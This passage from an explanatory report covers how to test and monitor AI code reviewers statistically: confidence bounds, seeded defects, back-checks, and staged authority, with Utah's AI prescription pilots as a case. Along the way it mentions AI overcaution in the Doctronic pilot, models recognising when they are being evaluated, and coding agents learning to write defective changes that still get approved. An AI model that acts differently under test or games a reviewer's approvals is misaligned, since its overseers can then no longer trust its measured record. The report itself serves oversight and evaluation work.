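Gatta and colleagues explain that the registry is weak because it identifies an entry, not the person or firm that profits from it. An owner can abandon an entry with a bad record and register another, or run several agents that praise one another. A registry could fix this by requiring a verified company behind each entry, as the A-corp proposal would, or a deposit large enough to make abandoning the entry expensive.

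Even a verified company could register one model and serve another, so a deployer that relies on a registry still needs to run its own fingerprint tests.

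## Testing a reviewer before use: how many cases it takes

A new version of an AI reviewer has no track record, so the deployer has to test it on work with known defects. Suppose the payments company tests the new version on seriously defective changes and it rejects every one. Ten rejections would be much weaker evidence than a thousand, and the company can calculate the difference.

### The rule of three

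A reviewer with a true miss rate of $m$ catches $n$ test cases in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$, if each case is an independent draw from the serious defects it will meet in service. A reviewer that misses 10% of defects has a 35% chance of catching ten in a row but less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a miss rate of 10% is hard to believe after 29 straight catches.

The upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have had a chance of exactly 5%:

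$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $m$ the logarithm of $1-m$ is about $-m$, so $n \times m$ is about 3, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound behind this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

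| Upper bound on the miss rate | Defective cases needed, with no misses | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

The 95% confidence means that a company using this method on many reviewers would set the bound too low in at most 5% of its tests, but it couldn't tell which ones.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, looked at AI rules in the EU, China and the US and found that none of them gives an acceptable failure rate as a number, so these rules don't settle which row a deployer should aim for. In aviation, a function as critical as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that with tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so aviation also relies on strict control of software development.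 Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable rate for AI systems, with statistics used only to check whether a system meets it.

Until that happens, the payments company has to base its target on its own costs. If each percentage point costs half a million dollars a year, lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% rules out at most 450,000 dollars of yearly damage but takes ten times as many cases.

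### When the reviewer misses a few

Most tests turn up some misses. For $k$ misses in $n$ cases, the exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of $m$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^i(1-m)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The left side is the probability that a reviewer with miss rate $m$ would miss $k$ cases or fewer. With no misses, it reduces to $(1-m)^n$, which gives the rule of three. The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) solves the equation for $m$.

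| Misses | Upper bound after 500 cases | Cases needed for an upper bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.95% | 473 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 628 |
| 5 | 2.09% | 1,049 |

One miss in 500 is an observed rate of 0.2%, but the upper bound is almost five times as high. The ratio between the two shrinks as misses increase. A version that missed 50 of 500 would have an observed rate of 10% and an upper bound of 12.5%.

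The company should decide the number of cases before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after one miss and to 628 after two, and stops as soon as the table allows it to claim a miss rate below 1%. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Editing the instructions after a miss and rerunning the same cases is worse, because the second result shows only that the reviewer can now pass those cases.

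### Three years of changes for a six-month reviewer

Only defective items help measure how often a reviewer misses defects. If the payments company took 299 changes at random, one or two of them would have a serious defect. Even if there were two and the reviewer caught both, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 78%.

One serious defect turns up in every 200 changes, so collecting 2,995 natural defects takes about 599,000 changes. Someone also has to check every change thoroughly enough to find the defects independently of the reviewer. At 15 minutes and 20 dollars per change, that costs 12 million dollars. Collecting that many changes also takes three years, but each version is in service for only six months. The company sees 500 serious defects in that time, so even a version that missed none would leave service with an upper bound of 0.6% on its miss rate.

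The company can avoid the wait by testing each new version on old changes whose defects are now known. At GitLab's price of $0.25 a review, running a version on 2,995 of them costs about $750. Collecting the changes costs more, and the collection leaves out defects that nobody ever found, which are probably the hardest to find. Once the reviewer is in use, the company can add cases by planting known defects in live work.

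A smaller test is often enough. If a provider promises a miss rate below 10% and the reviewer's true miss rate is 5%, testing it on about 180 defective cases gives the company an 80% chance of getting an upper confidence bound below 10%.

### Telling two versions apart

Comparing versions usually takes more cases than checking one against a limit, because both results are uncertain. If the versions have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and each gets its own set of cases, the number needed per version is roughly

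$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[m_1(1-m_1)+m_2(1-m_2)\big]}{(m_1-m_2)^2}$$

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of reporting an improvement that doesn't exist, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Telling a 2% miss rate from 1% takes about 1,800 defective cases per version, or almost two years of the payments company's natural defects. With 500 per version, the company would detect the difference only a little more than a third of the time. Telling 10% from 5% takes about 340 per version, so the company could check whether a costly improvement had halved a 10% miss rate.

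Giving both versions the same cases helps, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Suppose the new version catches everything the old one caught, and half of what it missed. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed on five cases, the chance that all five would favour the new one is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The company would need about 670 cases to have an 80% chance of seeing at least five disagreements. If the new version also misses some defects that the old one caught, the company would need more cases.

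### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur studied red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model, but the same calculation works for misses. It asks how much a result should shift someone's belief between two specific rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. A clean result is likelier from the better reviewer, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

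$$\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^n$$

A reviewer that misses 1% of cases is 0.22 times as likely to make 299 catches in a row as one that misses 0.5%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should therefore still give the 1% rate a chance of about 18% after seeing such a run. Kaur calculates that it takes 138 catches in a row to halve the odds of the 1% rate and 458 to cut them to a tenth.

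Clean results quickly become weaker evidence as failures get rarer. If the two possible failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean cases only multiply the odds of the worse rate by 0.77, whereas one failure among the 520 would multiply them by 1.54. When the worse rate is double the better one, a clean test of this size is stronger evidence than a test with one failure only if the worse rate is above about 0.13%.

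A feasible test therefore reveals little about very rare misses. Kaur estimates that even 100,000 clean cases couldn't halve the odds of a failure rate below about 1 in 70,000. If the payments company fears a miss that rare, such as the one that would let thieves empty customers' accounts, it needs another safeguard, like a limit on how much money any one change can move.

### What AI code reviewers miss in published tests

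*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, gave those pull requests to AI reviewers as if they were new, and counted how often a comment identified the bug. On 174 cases, the two best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, but 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by reading its comments would have been happy with it.

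The two best systems found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs. They might do better in practice, because these bugs had all got past any people who reviewed the changes, and the AI systems built for the test couldn't run the code. On the other hand, Pereira and colleagues had removed bugs that a model judged impossible to prevent by review. They also counted comments, not approvals, and a reviewer could reject a bad change for some unrelated reason.

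The same model does much better on easier cases. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, built a benchmark from 2,269 real multi-round reviews. The models could read the earlier discussion and had to find defects that human reviewers had raised. GPT-5.2 found 56.1% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63.0%.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 small synthetic changes with planted bugs and on 50 real pull requests. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a reviewer's findings that are right with the share of known defects it finds. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five, scored 0.847 on the synthetic changes and 0.066 on the real ones.

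The score of 0.066 is probably too low. The real cases were pull requests that fixed bugs, and a program made the answer key by marking the lines each fix changed, which nobody checked. If the models saw the finished fix, a good reviewer should have found little wrong with it. The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real pull requests with an answer key curated by people, still less than half its synthetic score. Kumar and colleagues did the work as part of a project that makes an AI code review tool, but the result is unfavorable to such tools.

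A reviewer can also look excellent by rejecting almost everything. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models short programs, half of them buggy, and asked whether each did what its description required. In the largest set, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the buggy programs and rejected 35.9% of the correct ones when asked only for a yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted none of about 500 buggy programs but rejected 74.1% of the correct ones. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its miss rate in that second test, but it rejected too many correct programs to be usable.

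More demanding prompts had a similar effect on some other models, but not all. A test therefore needs sound changes as well as defective ones. Sound changes are easy to collect, since they make up 199 of every 200 changes at the payments company.

These models are old by late 2026 standards. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, Kumar and colleagues tested versions available in March 2026, and GPT-4o is older still. Providers have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which probably miss less. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of what a reviewer bought today would miss, but they do give the company a reason to test it. If the reviewer still missed two thirds of defects, a test would show this quickly, because it would have only a 1 in 59,049 chance of catching ten in a row.

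### Misses that come in groups

The rule of three treats test cases as independent, but a reviewer that misses one defect will often miss others of the same kind. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, all five models found about 70% of the security bugs, while four of the five found none of the performance bugs. No model found anything in 19 of the 150 cases. Zheng and colleagues also found that most models had difficulty with the same kinds of defect, although the differences between kinds were smaller. On average, the models found 56% of missing checks and 39% of problems with how the code was organised.

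Suppose the payments company tests 300 defective changes made up of 30 types with 10 variants each. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would carry the same information, is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

where $b$ is the number of cases per type and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two cases of the same type. At $\rho = 0$ the results are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ the reviewer catches either every variant of a type or none.

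| Correlation within a type | Effective cases | Upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If a reviewer catches every defect, the results contain no variation from which to measure the correlation, so they can't show which row applies. The company has to estimate the correlation from earlier versions' misses or assume a cautious value. Collecting 300 different types of defect is better than asking a model for ten variants of each of 30 types.

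### Cases that differ from the real work

If a test has the wrong mix of cases, making it larger only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong accuracy. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could correct the estimate by weighting the results by the real ratio, but not by adding more pictures in the same proportions.

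The payments company can do the same with defect types if it knows how common each type is. Its past defects are a reasonable guide until the work changes, for example when coding agents start writing most of the code and make different mistakes than people do.

Training data can also spoil a test. The bugs that Pereira and colleagues used are public, so the models may have seen the fixes during training. If a reviewer recognises half of 299 cases from its training data, only about 150 test it on new work, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 2% instead of 1%. The company is safer using its own unpublished defects, preferably ones more recent than the model's training data.

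### Mistakes in the answer key

An answer key can label sound cases as defective and defective cases as sound. If 1% of the cases labeled defective are actually sound, a perfect reviewer will approve them and appear to miss 1% of defects. It would then fail a test for a 0.1% miss rate, with about 30 apparent misses in 2,995 cases. A company aiming for that rate therefore needs a key with far fewer than one error in a thousand, and people rarely label defects that accurately.

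Grading errors that credit the reviewer with catches it didn't make are more dangerous. If the grader counts one miss in five as a catch, 299 clean results rule out only miss rates above 1.25%, rather than above 1%. This matters most when a model does the grading. Pereira and colleagues had three developers label 60 comments. Their model grader agreed with the majority on 71.7% of them, but pairs of developers agreed on only 48% to 75%.

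Counting approvals and rejections avoids most of these disputes. But a reviewer that rejects a change that charges customers twice because its variable names are untidy has caught the defect only by luck. The author will tidy the names and submit the same defect again. The company should therefore check the reviewer's stated reasons for at least a sample of the defects it catches.

### People who adapt to the test

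*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite test can rule out an adversary who behaves normally until the system has passed and then changes tactics. At the payments company, a thief could wait until a reviewer is in service and then look for something it overlooks.

A similar effect can occur without bad intentions. If a coding agent learns from the reviewer's verdicts, it may learn to write changes that get approved, including some that are defective. The miss rate would then rise even though the reviewer hadn't changed.

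### Misses of a kind nobody has seen

A deployer can often deal with a known kind of miss. For example, if a reviewer overlooks retries that charge customers twice, a payments company can add a mechanical check for them. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how likely the next case is to fail in a way that no earlier case did.

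The classic estimate of the chance that the next case reveals a new type of failure, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. If a reviewer misses 50 of 500 defects and 12 of those misses are each the only one of its type, the chance that the next defect produces a new type of miss is about 12 in 500, or 2.4%. Types seen once are a good guide because they could easily not have appeared in the test.

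Li and colleagues turn this into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester looks at it. Their method works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that at least 1% of cases will still fail in a new way. If he bets the maximum, each case without a new type of failure increases his money by 1%, and each new type costs him 99% of it. If the claim is true, he can't expect to gain, and the chance that he ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. So if he reaches 20 dollars, the company can reject the claim and stop testing, even if it checked after every case.

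At the maximum bet, this takes 302 cases in a row without a new type of failure, compared with 299 for a fixed test. But a single new type would then lose the gambler nearly everything, so the actual method averages over many bet sizes and starting points. This takes more cases but tolerates new failures along the way. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound that allowed for repeated checking, and even than one valid only for a single check.

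Li and colleagues also extend the method to test cases whose mix differs from that of the real work, and to cheap, imperfect graders supplemented with some correct labels. Someone still has to decide when two misses are the same type. If the payments company files every payment error under "payments", it will soon stop seeing new types and may stop testing too early.

### Learning more from fewer cases

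A company learns more from each harder case, as long as good and poor reviewers perform differently on it. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure exposes a bad system 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a type of defect that a poor reviewer misses 90% of the time and a good one misses 10% of the time. If a reviewer catches one such defect, the odds that it is poor rather than good fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary test needs about 4,400 cases without a failure to shift the odds as much between a reviewer that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 0.05% of the time.

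If good reviewers also miss these defects 85% of the time, a catch shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The company therefore has to know how other reviewers did on its hard cases, and assume that reviewers who do better on them also do better on ordinary ones. The miss rate on hard cases also differs from the miss rate in service. Hard cases are best for rejecting weak reviewers before the company pays for a longer test.

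Dividing the cases by severity puts the effort where the money is. Suppose one serious defect in ten at the payments company affects how it moves money, and these defects cause 30 million of the 50 million dollars of damage that would occur each year without review. The company can afford 358 test cases, and the reviewer catches them all:

| How the company divides 358 cases | Bound for money-moving defects | Bound for other defects | Highest yearly damage within both bounds |
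|---|---|---|---|
| In natural proportions, 36 and 322 | 8.0% | 0.9% | 2.6 million dollars |
| Weighted to severity, 299 and 59 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 1.3 million dollars |

The same number of cases halves the damage the company can't rule out. Because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, both hold with about 90% confidence. The method assumes that the company can tell which defects are severe and knows how much damage each group causes.

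Results from an earlier version can replace some new cases. If the earlier version caught all 600 of its test defects and the company counts each result as a quarter of a case, those results are worth 150 cases, and the new version needs only 149 catches to reach a bound of 1%. The company has to choose the fraction by judging how similar the versions are, since no formula supplies it. Reusing old results is reasonable after a small edit to the instructions but risky after the provider retrains the model, because a new weakness wouldn't appear in them.

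Adding a second reviewer from a different provider offers the largest reduction in test defects needed. If each reviewer catches all 29 test defects, the upper bound on each one's miss rate is about 10%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss at most about 1% of defects, and the company has used 29 test defects instead of 299. But if both reviewers miss the same defects, the pair could miss nearly 10%, and the test results would be the same in either case.

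All five models failed on the same 19 cases, which suggests that it is unsafe to assume reviewers' misses are independent. Kumar and colleagues also report that combining two models made the results worse, but this is hard to interpret. They say they kept every finding from both models, yet the pairs found a smaller share of the defects than Haiku did alone, which shouldn't be possible. The company can test its own pair by giving both reviewers the same defects and counting those both miss, but it again needs 299 cases to show a joint miss rate of 1%.

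## Measuring a reviewer in service, and widening or withdrawing its authority

A test before use can include only defects the company already knows about, and the work keeps changing after the test. The payments company therefore has to keep measuring each version of the reviewer while that version approves real changes. It can plant defects, re-examine a random sample of what the reviewer approved, and trace failures back to the approvals that let them through. Each method finds misses that the others don't, and together they give the version's *track record*, the count of its hits, misses and false alarms.

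### Planting defects

A *seeded defect* is a known defect that someone plants in real work to see whether the reviewer catches it. The procedure at the payments company could be:

1. An engineer outside the team that runs the reviewer picks a past defect, such as a retry that charges a card twice, and rewrites it to fit a current change.
2. The engineer submits a copy of the change with the defect in it, by the same route as any other change, and adds it to a sealed list.
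3. The company records the reviewer's verdict and its stated reasons.
4. Software blocks everything on the sealed list from taking effect, whatever the verdict.

Seeding ten defects a day over the 125 working days of a version's life gives 1,250 defects. If the version catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.24%. The extra reviews cost about 300 dollars at 0.25 dollars each. Writing the defects, at half an hour each, takes 625 hours of an engineer's time and costs 50,000 dollars, as much as an average miss costs.

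That bound covers only the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant. If those kinds make up 80% of the serious defects in real changes, a reviewer that catches all of them and misses everything else will have a perfect seeding record and a true miss rate of 20%. Planting many variants of one defect also weakens the bound. If the 1,250 planted defects consist of 50 types with 25 variants each, and the correlation within a type is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 216 independent cases, and the bound rises to 1.4%.

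Seeded defects also have to look like ordinary work, because models can often recognise a test. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Airports have seeded their screeners' work with fake threats for decades. With *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to raise the alarm, the machine displays a message saying that the threat was fake and whether the screener caught it. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener without anyone carrying a weapon to the checkpoint.

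Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined how to judge a single screener from projected threat images. A screener sees too few of these images in a short period, so they recommended pooling the data. They also recommended using a large library of images that represents the real threats, and allowing for how hard each image is, since the angle of the object and the clutter around it matter a great deal. An AI reviewer can work through enough cases in days, but building a representative set of cases and allowing for their difficulty is as hard for code as it is for luggage.

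People may also get better at finding threats when threats are frequent. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners. They also found a larger share of threats when threats were common, and they did better on rare threats right after a short period in which threats were frequent and they received feedback.

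A deployer should expect only the measurement from a stateless reviewer, not this second benefit, because each instance starts with no record that the last thousand changes were sound.

Projected images also test only the person at the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body scanners and searches, so their results aren't comparable with scores on projected images, but a good score didn't guarantee a safe checkpoint. At the payments company, seeded changes won't reveal an engineer who has found a way to skip review.

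### Back-checking what the reviewer approved

A *back-check* is an independent second examination of a random sample of reviewed items, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The sample should include approvals as well as rejections, even though only rejections draw complaints.

The reviewer at the payments company rejects 2,890 changes a year, of which 900 have serious defects and 1,990 are false alarms. An engineer who re-reads all the rejections will learn how many were false alarms but not the miss rate. The rejections would look the same whether the year's changes contained 900 serious defects, in which case the reviewer missed none, or 1,800, in which case it missed half. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias.

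The sample therefore has to come from the approvals, and it should be random, because a manager might pick easy ones. The second examiner shouldn't see the reviewer's reasons. It also helps to mix in some rejections, so that the examiner can't assume every case has already passed.

Checking 4,000 of the year's 197,110 approvals at 15 minutes each costs 80,000 dollars and should turn up about two misses. That would imply about 100 misses in the whole year. Since the reviewer caught 900 defects, its miss rate would be 10%. But the upper bound for two misses in 4,000 is 0.16% of approvals, or about 310 misses in the year, which would make the miss rate 26%.

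So back-checks measure the miss rate much less precisely than seeding does. They are still worth doing because they can find kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. The company can find more misses by taking half the sample from the 4,000 riskiest approvals, which were assumed earlier to contain 30 of the 100 misses. It would find about 15 of those 30. It then has to weight each group's miss rate by the group's share of all approvals, or the record will make the reviewer look far worse than it is.

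The back-checker misses defects too. If the back-checker finds only half of the defects the reviewer missed, the true number is about twice the number found. The company can estimate the share found by planting known defects in the back-checker's pile.

### Following up failures

The third source is problems that appear after approval. Each time an engineer reverts a change, a customer complains or a system fails, someone finds the related approval, judges whether a competent reviewer could have caught the defect with the information available, and records the result for the version of the reviewer that gave the approval.

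This gives a minimum for the miss rate. If 40 misses came to light in a year in which the reviewer caught 900 defects, the miss rate was at least 40 in 940, or 4.3%. The true rate could be much higher, because some defects surface late or never, and others are never traced to a change. A deployer should be especially wary of treating "no incidents so far" as a reason to give a reviewer more authority.

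### What goes into the record

Overall accuracy is no use in a record when serious defects are this rare. Here is what the company might keep instead for one version, with invented results:

| January to June, 100,000 changes | Changes that move money | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects planted | 500, of 20 types | 750, of 60 types |
| Seeded defects missed | 0 | 3 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, if cases are independent | 0.6% | 1.0% |
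| Share of approvals back-checked | 10% | 1% |
| Misses found by back-checks | 1, of a type never planted | 0 |
| Known failures traced to an approval | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms, as a share of sound changes | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Who planted and checked | Internal audit | Internal audit |

The reviewer caught all 500 defects planted in money-moving changes, but the row on back-checks shows that rechecking one in ten of its approvals found a serious defect it had passed. If the sample is typical, about ten such defects got through, of the 50 or so that arrive in those changes in six months. One miss is too little evidence to be sure of that, but it is enough reason to start planting defects of that type.

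The last row belongs there because the party that measures usually has an interest in the result. In a well-known example, Epic, a US maker of hospital software, had reported that its model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) ranked patients by risk with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63, and at the alert level examined it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Some of the gap may come from how each party defined sepsis, which is also chosen by the party that measures.

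Outside measurement has weaknesses too. An evaluator who visits for a month sees far fewer cases than the provider does, and one whom the provider chose and paid has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors. The best combination is probably the provider's counts, broken down as in the table, with an outside body planting its own defects and repeating a random sample of the checks.

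### Treating the record as a licence

The payments company can use a version's record to decide what that version may approve alone. It first sets the damage it will accept. Without review, defects in money-moving changes would cost 30 million dollars a year and other defects 20 million. If the company accepts at most 300,000 dollars a year from each group, the bounds on the miss rate have to be 1% for money-moving changes and 1.5% for the rest.

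| Stage | What the version may approve alone | What it needs first | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A clean test before use | An engineer reads every approval |
| 2 | Changes that don't move money | A bound of 1.5% on those changes (199 seeded defects, no misses) | Back-checks of 1%, and every money-moving approval |
| 3 | Money-moving changes too, up to a set sum | A bound of 1% on those changes (299 seeded defects, no misses) and no unexplained miss in the back-checks | Back-checks of 10% of money-moving approvals and 1% of the rest |

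At ten seeded defects a day, a version would need 50 of its 125 working days to reach stage 3. The company would do better to plant 50 a day for the first two weeks and fewer afterwards. Reading every approval in stage 1 would occupy 25 engineers, but only the first version needs that. Later versions can give verdicts that don't count while the previous version keeps its authority.

The company should also set the trigger for suspension in advance. If a single missed seed were enough, a version with a miss rate of 0.5%, well inside the limit, would be suspended in 78% of blocks of 300 seeds. A trigger of four misses in a block would suspend that version only about 7% of the time, and would catch a version whose miss rate had risen to 3% about 98% of the time. The company should suspend a version at once, whatever its miss count, if a change it approved causes a real loss of money or if an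 alarm suggests that the provider has changed the model.

A suspended version returns to stage 1, at least for the kind of change that went wrong. The threat of suspension is credible only if the deployer can manage without that version. A company that has let its human reviewers go will be tempted to keep a failing version running, so it needs engineers who can review the riskiest changes, an older version it still trusts, or a willingness to let changes wait.

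### Changes agreed in advance

Each new version has to qualify for its authority again, which takes a lot of work if versions change often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to reduce this work for medical devices. Normally the maker of a device needs new permission before it significantly changes the device's software. Under a 2022 law, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make the changes in the plan without asking again.

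In its final guidance on plans for changing AI software, from December 2024, the FDA asks the maker for three things. The first is a description of the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The second is a protocol that sets out the data the maker will use, how it will retrain and test the model, the results each change must reach, and how it will release the update. The third is an assessment of the risks of the changes and how the protocol controls them. The maker can't use the plan to release a change that fails the agreed tests or falls outside the plan.

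The guidance sets no general pass mark. The maker proposes one, and the FDA accepts or rejects it. Since a covered change needs no new submission, the results mostly stay in the maker's own quality records, and outsiders have little evidence for judging the scheme.

In 2018 the FDA authorised the diabetic eye-disease software that Digital Diagnostics now sells. The trial behind that decision, which Abràmoff and colleagues published, set targets of detecting at least 85% of patients with the disease and clearing at least 82.5% of those without it. The software detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Its observed miss rate was therefore 12.8%, with a 95% interval that ran up to 18.2%. That rate met the detection target, which allowed up to 15% of cases to be missed, but the software would have failed if the target had applied to the upper end of that interval.

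A deployer can copy the arrangement for its own reviewer. For example, a reviewer whose instructions have been edited could keep its authority if it catches a fixed set of seeded defects, while one with new model weights would always go back to stage 1.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah has the closest thing so far to a staged licence for an AI reviewer. Doctronic's AI system checks requests there to renew prescriptions, approves the routine ones and sends the rest to a doctor. State and federal law technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

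The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI system to renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and patients keep their right to sue the company. The state promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals, so their licences are at less risk than usual.

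In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, together with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of them, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments applied to the skin. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes its conditions, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the patient numbers. The newer agreement is stricter where it matters most:

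| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | First 250 patients: a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy gets it | First 100 patients: two doctors review each prescription beforehand |
| Phase 2 | Next 1,000 patients: doctors review every decision afterwards | About 500 patients: doctors review every case afterwards |
| Phase 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review at least 10% of cases |
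| Needed to advance | Results on named measures, with no pass marks | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed "hard stop" (a patient who must not get the drug) |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement for the first pilot only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, but said the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks.

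The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after its January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Doctors found 69% of the AI's escalations appropriate and the other 31% overcautious.

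The AI agreed with the first doctor on 91% of requests, but by that doctor's judgment it let through a quarter of the requests that needed a doctor's attention. Out of 100 requests, it correctly escalated about 19 and recommended about 6.5 renewals that the doctor wouldn't have approved as they stood. A second doctor sided with the AI in most of the disputed cases, which raises agreement to 97% and lowers the share it let through to about 10%.

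These aren't strictly miss rates, because a renewal that could have used another blood test isn't necessarily dangerous. Doctronic's analysis rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, and nobody had reported a serious incident by about the third month, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The same page reports that an outside team looking for ways to abuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

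The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor had little chance of noticing. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is sensible, but it can't reveal an omission that affects every reviewer equally. The state has since started an independent evaluation. It has also removed one drug from the list, a small withdrawal of authority.

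### Pass marks that suit the business

Doctronic's agreement lists "AI approval rate" among its benchmarks for the first phase, and time to renewal and patient satisfaction for the last. A system can improve on all three by approving more. No pass marks are written down, so whoever decides on the next phase can set them after seeing the results.

After the findings on overcaution, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer false alarms would help patients, but the change may also let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped, so the company should measure both kinds of error again before the new setting counts as safe. The state seems to understand this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that it would like less overcaution eventually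 but isn't "rushing to see that happen".

The same pressure exists inside a deployer. A manager who would have to find 25 engineers if the reviewer failed should not set its pass mark. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result should write down the pass marks and the suspension trigger before the reviewer gives its first verdict.

### Records too short for the authority they support

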